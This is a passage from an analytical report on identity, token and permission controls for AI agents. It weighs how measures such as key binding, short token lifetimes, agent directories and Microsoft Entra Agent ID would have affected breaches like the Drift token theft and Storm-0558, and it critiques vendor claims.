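Key binding might have stopped the Drift intruder from copying hundreds of companies' tokens and using them elsewhere, depending on where Drift kept the keys. According to a summary of Mandiant's investigation on Salesloft's trust page, the intruder also took secrets from environment variables, where developers often keep private keys. If Drift had kept its keys there, the intruder would have had both the tokens and the keys, and the binding would have been useless.

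With the keys in separate hardware, the copied tokens would not have worked on their own. The intruder could still have used Drift's machines to sign requests, but only by staying inside Drift's environment for the whole theft, which lasted at least ten days. In the actual breach, some of the requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. An intruder who has to stay inside is easier to notice, and shutting down the servers would have ended the access. This is why the entry in the table is "limited".

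The same question affects the entry for short lifetimes. According to The Hacker News (2025), the thieves took refresh tokens along with the access tokens, but a hosted application normally also needs its own secret to renew a token. If the thieves had Drift's secret, limiting access tokens to an hour would only have made them send an extra request every hour. If they didn't, the limit could have ended the thefts on the first day, and the entry "no difference" is wrong.

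Drift also had its own identity in Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user" in Salesforce's logs, so the logs could already separate Drift's activity from an employee's. That made the thefts easier to investigate but didn't prevent them, because the thief's requests also used Drift's identity.

Instant revocation would have helped very little, because all the thefts that Larsen and colleagues give dates for happened before Salesloft announced the problem. It would have helped much more if someone had noticed the first large export.

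### A forged token passes every check

The Storm-0558 row reads "no difference" throughout. Someone who holds an identity provider's signing key can forge a token containing whatever a service checks for. The token can name an approved agent and its user, list narrow or broad permissions, expire in five minutes and contain the fingerprint of a key that the forger made. Every check succeeds because they all rely on the same signature. Canceling a token doesn't help, since the forger can make another.

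Most of the agent proposals therefore share this weakness. Some add a signature that the identity provider doesn't control. In Ganesan's design, the service checks the agent's signature itself, even if it leaves policy decisions to the identity provider. A forged token alone shouldn't be enough if the service requires both the token and the signature. But if the service also lets people log in through the identity provider, a forger can use a token in the sales manager's name to open her mail without posing as an agent. Ganesan's threat model excludes a compromised identity provider.

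Older, more routine measures would have helped, namely replacing signing keys on schedule and checking that a consumer key can't open business accounts. Neither is specific to agents, though both would benefit them.

### What Microsoft's agent identities enforce

Products with some of these properties are now on sale, so there is a little evidence from use. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in a company's directory, became generally available in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). Microsoft publishes instructions for using it with agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

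Microsoft's product page calls the system "secure-by-default". The technical documentation is more qualified.

| Matter | What the product enforces | What it leaves to administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the directory | Blocks the most powerful roles and some broad permissions | Whether to assign any of more than 80 other roles |
| Requests for tokens | Allows them unless a policy says otherwise | Policies that block unapproved or high-risk agents |
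| A responsible person | Requires a sponsor | Naming a technical owner, and replacing a sponsor who leaves |
| Expiry | None for permissions granted directly | Using packages of permissions that expire |
| Disabled agents | Refuses them new tokens | Removing their old permissions |

According to Microsoft's guide to authorization, even an administrator can't make an agent a Global Administrator or give it full control of all user accounts. The guide says that only lower-privileged roles are open to agents, but its list includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage a company's mail and document systems. These blocks also mainly protect the directory. An agent can still get permission to read a user's whole mailbox, so the sales manager's six years of mail are as exposed as before.

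Microsoft's identity provider checks a set of rules, called Conditional Access policies, before it issues a token. According to Microsoft's security guidance, without such a policy every request from an agent identity is "allowed by default". The agent gains no new permissions, but nothing else stops it from using the ones it has. The guidance also warns that unless a company adds a risk-based policy, the system can mark an agent as high-risk and still issue it tokens.

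Those policies cost extra, since Microsoft requires a license for them and another for Agent 365, its agent management product. When an agent acts for a user, Microsoft applies the policies to the user, not to the agent. A company that wanted to restrict the sales manager's assistant more tightly than the manager would have to limit the assistant's permissions, because a policy naming the assistant wouldn't apply when it acted for the manager.

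Microsoft has become stricter about approval. Entra Diff (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation and summarizes them with AI, reported in August that administrators must authorize certain agents' delegated permissions in advance, because attempts to ask the user now fail. Requiring administrator approval would have helped Vercel most, but Microsoft's rule wouldn't have applied there. The employee had connected an outside product to a Google account, and a company's agent directory can't control agents that are never added to it.

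Microsoft also lets an administrator grant permissions to a blueprint, a template for creating agents, and every agent made from it inherits them. If 300 employees each get an assistant from one blueprint, a single decision about its permissions can limit all 300 assistants or give them all too much access.

### Flaws in the new layer

Adding a system to manage agents also adds something to attack. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw in a Microsoft role for managing agents, which let anyone with the role take over accounts belonging to unrelated software, including some with far more power. This was possible because Microsoft had built agent identities on the same kind of directory record as other software accounts, and the limits on the role didn't fully separate the two. Silverfort, which sells identity security, reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and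 Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by April 9, when the product was still in preview or had only just left it.

About 99% of Silverfort's customers had at least one highly privileged software account, and a little over half already used agent identities, which suggests why such a flaw matters. But few had assigned the faulty role, so the practical exposure in early 2026 was probably small.

Compass Security (2026) tested Microsoft's list of blocked permissions in June and found that some permissions still open to agents had effects similar to blocked ones. A list of forbidden permissions is hard to complete, like the exceptions that Tymshare's staff added for their compiler. Microsoft says its list will change over time.

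These findings show that outsiders are examining the product and that Microsoft fixed at least one serious problem in under six weeks. They don't show whether companies that use agent identities suffer fewer or smaller breaches. To find out, someone would have to compare those companies with similar ones that don't use agent identities, and the vendors hold most of the data.

### What the sellers claim

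Vendors are less hesitant about what their products would have prevented. In a series of articles about agent security, Okta goes through recent incidents and names an Okta product that could have helped with each, but it describes no tests. It blames the Drift breach on tokens that stayed active for months after anyone needed them. That explanation fits a company that had stopped using Drift but left the connection in place, and Mandiant found one possible victim of that kind. Most of the publicly known victims seem to have still been using Drift, so any sensible policy would have kept their tokens active. Okta also writes that the breach compromised more than 700 organizations, although Google had called them potentially affected.

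Some of Okta's other claims go beyond the standards behind them. Okta presents the identity assertion grant as a way to record the whole chain of delegation, but the current draft makes naming even one agent optional. Okta also advertises revocation in under a second, but this works only if the application acts on the revocation message.

Okta also suggests that human approval could have helped against state hackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack other organizations. But the hackers were the agent's users, so its approval requests would have gone to them. Finer permission checks on the victims' systems might have helped, but that is a reason to protect those systems rather than to give the attackers' agent an identity.

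Okta's case for ending access when the work ends is sound, and a good directory would help a company find forgotten connections. But the companies selling these products choose which incidents to discuss, describe the causes and supply the remedies, so their accounts are weak evidence of how much a product would have reduced any particular loss.

### What has to change outside the designs

A company can buy an agent directory in a week, but the applications its agents use may not accept the new credentials. Ganesan writes that adoption depends on identity providers and services accepting agents' signed statements. Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors' products use incompatible formats and that no single standard covers an agent's identity from registration to removal. If an agent uses twelve services and only nine accept key-bound tokens, it still needs API keys or bearer tokens for the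 other three, and thieves will look for those credentials.

Defaults matter because most people never change them. If Vercel had treated every environment variable as sensitive unless a customer chose otherwise, the employee's mistake would have done customers far less harm. None of the six columns covers that change. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults for these variables.

Old accounts are a harder problem because many have no owner and nobody may know what they do. Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity company WSO2, proposes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that companies give every agent an owner and, when they retire an agent, also remove any helpers and delegations that came from it. Microsoft's sponsor requirement does part of this for new agents. Agents already running on ordinary application accounts keep those accounts until someone moves the agents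 off them, and Microsoft offers a guide for this.

Even a new agent can end up like Microsoft's old test application. If its sponsor changes jobs and the company hasn't set up the process that finds a replacement, the directory will keep listing someone who no longer has anything to do with the agent. If an administrator disables the agent but doesn't delete it, its permissions remain in the directory. Anyone who later turns it back on, even by mistake, restores all of them without a new approval.

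Vendors' stores of tokens may be the hardest thing to change, because hosted agents need access while their users are away. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained why it kept customers' tokens in its cloud environment. It probably did so because Drift couldn't have worked without them. A vendor can still delete tokens for connections that nobody uses. If, hypothetically, a fifth of 700 companies had stopped using a product, deleting their tokens would cut the number exposed in a theft to 560.

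Kalyanasundaram describes a separate vault that stores the refresh tokens and issues the agent a short-lived token with limited permissions when it needs one. An intruder who got into the agent's servers would then find much less to steal, although attackers would have reason to target the vault. A company can also run the agent on its own systems, as customers of Context.ai's business product do, but it then has to detect break-ins itself.
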